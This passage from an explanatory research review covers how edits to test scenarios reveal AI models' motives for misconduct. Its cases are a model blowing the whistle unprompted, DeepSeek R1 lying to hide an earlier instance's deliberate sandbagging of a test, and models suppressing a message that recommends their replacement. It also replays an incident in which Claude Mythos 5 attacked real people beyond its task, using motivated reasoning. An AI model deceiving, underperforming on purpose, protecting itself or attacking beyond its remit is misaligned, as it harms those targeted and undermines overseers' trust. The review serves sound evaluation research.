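Ethical concern had the largest effect of any motive, but the 35% that remained shows that it wasn't the only one. The sentence about the automated workflow seems to have worked differently. When the document contained nothing worrying, the model never blew the whistle, with or without that sentence. Aditya and Gerson therefore treat the sentence as a condition that made the model more willing to act on its concerns, not as a concern in itself. So an edit can reduce a behaviour without removing a motive for it.

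Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate of whistleblowing from 65% to 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the country seemed hardly to matter. With several other motives removed, the move still lowered the rate only from 18% to 13%. But when the researchers also removed a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, the move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The odds of whistleblowing fell by about 22% in the first comparison and about 87% in the last, so the different starting rates don't fully explain the larger effect. The motives interact, which a tester who changed only the country would have missed.

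The model's own account gave a different order of importance. When it had to justify its changes to the email, its answers included protecting investors in 100% of cases, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. But a minor reason can appear every time, so these figures don't directly contradict the edits. When the model had to rank its motives, it put human rights first most often, which agrees with the edits.

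Aditya and Gerson also changed who would receive the email. The model told the company's board 88% of the time, a reporter 29%, a regulator 23% and landlords 11%. They infer that the model was acting to protect people with money at stake, since a model acting on ethics alone should have told everyone at more similar rates. But changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the email, so someone who cared only about human rights might still see no point in telling the landlord.

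An edit can change more than the tester intends, as gender swaps can. For example, changing the target of surveillance from people to vehicles makes the surveillance less unethical, but may also make it seem less illegal and less risky for investors. After this edit, the model stopped citing human rights, cited ethics in only 26% of cases, and shifted its justifications towards the law and investors. These stated reasons suggest that the edit mainly removed the ethical concern, as intended.

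### Loyalty to an earlier self

In another scenario, the model takes a simple mathematics test and finds a note from a previous instance of itself. In the note, the earlier instance says it made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then ask the model whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 falsely answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

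R1 might have lied because it objected to the weapons or because the note came from R1 itself. When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee but kept the reason the same, R1's rate of lying fell to 7.4%. Other models' rates fell by at most half. The researchers conclude that R1 lied to stay consistent with its earlier self.

They also tested two other explanations. One was that R1 thought the note fell outside the question, but when the previous instance had tampered for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. The other was that R1 trusted its own note more than the employee's, but its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

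Finally, they intervened in R1's reasoning by having it generate a different sentence whenever it wrote one about the previous instance's identity. The rate of false answers fell to 33.0%, so these sentences contributed to the deception but don't account for most of it. R1 may also have expected consequences for itself if it exposed its earlier self, but not if it exposed an employee. To separate that expectation from consistency, a tester could add a promise that reporting the tampering would have no effect on the model.

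### The danger of circular analysis

Serious misconduct is often rare, so researchers tend to adjust a scenario until they see some. This can distort what they learn from later edits, a problem Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis in their 12-factor study of unsanctioned behaviour.

Suppose researchers write a scenario that threatens to replace the model, and the model behaves well. They reword the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, and the misconduct becomes rarer. Almost any change was likely to reduce the rate, because the researchers chose that wording for having produced misconduct together with the threat. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had been protecting itself.

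Part of this is chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, whatever the wording and with or without a threat. If researchers try 20 wordings and run each 20 times, there is a 79% chance that at least one wording will produce misconduct in three or more runs, an apparent rate of at least 15%. If they pick that wording, remove the threat and run it again, the expected rate is 5%, so the threat will seem to have at least tripled the rate.

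New runs of the original scenario would expose this error. They wouldn't expose a wording that really does produce misconduct only when combined with the threat, because the misconduct would keep appearing. A control perturbation, such as changing the company's name, could show whether the scenario is so finely tuned that other edits also stop the misconduct.

CHIVE has a mild form of the same risk, because it measures a behaviour's original rate on the same responses that led it to flag that behaviour. A fall from 26 errors to 1 is far too large for this to explain, and about 90% of the effects that Karvonen and colleagues retested held up.

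Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each rewording on randomly chosen combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. A rewording therefore had to increase misconduct in general, not just when a threat was present. The scenarios still came from a search for misconduct, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

### Twelve factors, 23 models and 11 scenarios

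The study collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers call six of the twelve factors strategic because they affect whether misconduct would serve a goal. These include a threat to the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether people will review its actions. The researchers call the other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, non-strategic.

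To compare the two groups, they fitted the regression with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, and all 12. They then calculated

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

where A, B and C are how much each version improved the fit over a regression with no factors. If A is 30, B is 20 and C is 50, the share is 60%. For most models it was between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

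The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between goals, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect. If models misbehaved to bring about a result, they should have stopped when that result became impossible, so the researchers treat the finding as some evidence against that motive. They warn that the relevant details were often subtle and that the models may not have understood them.

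A large effect can also have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, an employee asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as misconduct. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless their goals conflicted with people's. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models often asked the user for clarification first. The edit strongly affected the measured behaviour, but the models may have been acting out of caution.

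The regression also assumes that each factor changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If a factor matters only when others are absent, as the country did for Kimi K2.5, the regression averages its strong and weak effects.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test gave the model internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the most severe attack, on the maintainer of a software project, caused no real-world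 harm.

The model had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, the model relies on a summary of earlier work. They edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

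The edits changed what the model wrote about attacking but did not stop it from attacking. With about four edits, it began to write in most cases that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31% given so few runs, but the prohibition clearly had a large effect.

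These results suggest that the model didn't simply misunderstand the summary, because it reached the right conclusion from the same summary when someone asked. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such tools also write these files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

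The model might also treat anything that nobody has expressly forbidden as permitted, which would explain why a prohibition worked when information about harm didn't. But a direct question draws attention to the harm, and the model may not have considered it while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the question during the task and then letting the model continue. If it stopped attacking, it had probably overlooked the harm. If it acknowledged the harm and attacked anyway, inattention couldn't be the whole explanation.

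Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven models in the replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models may be better behaved, but they also suspected that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be harmed. It might act differently on the real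 internet.
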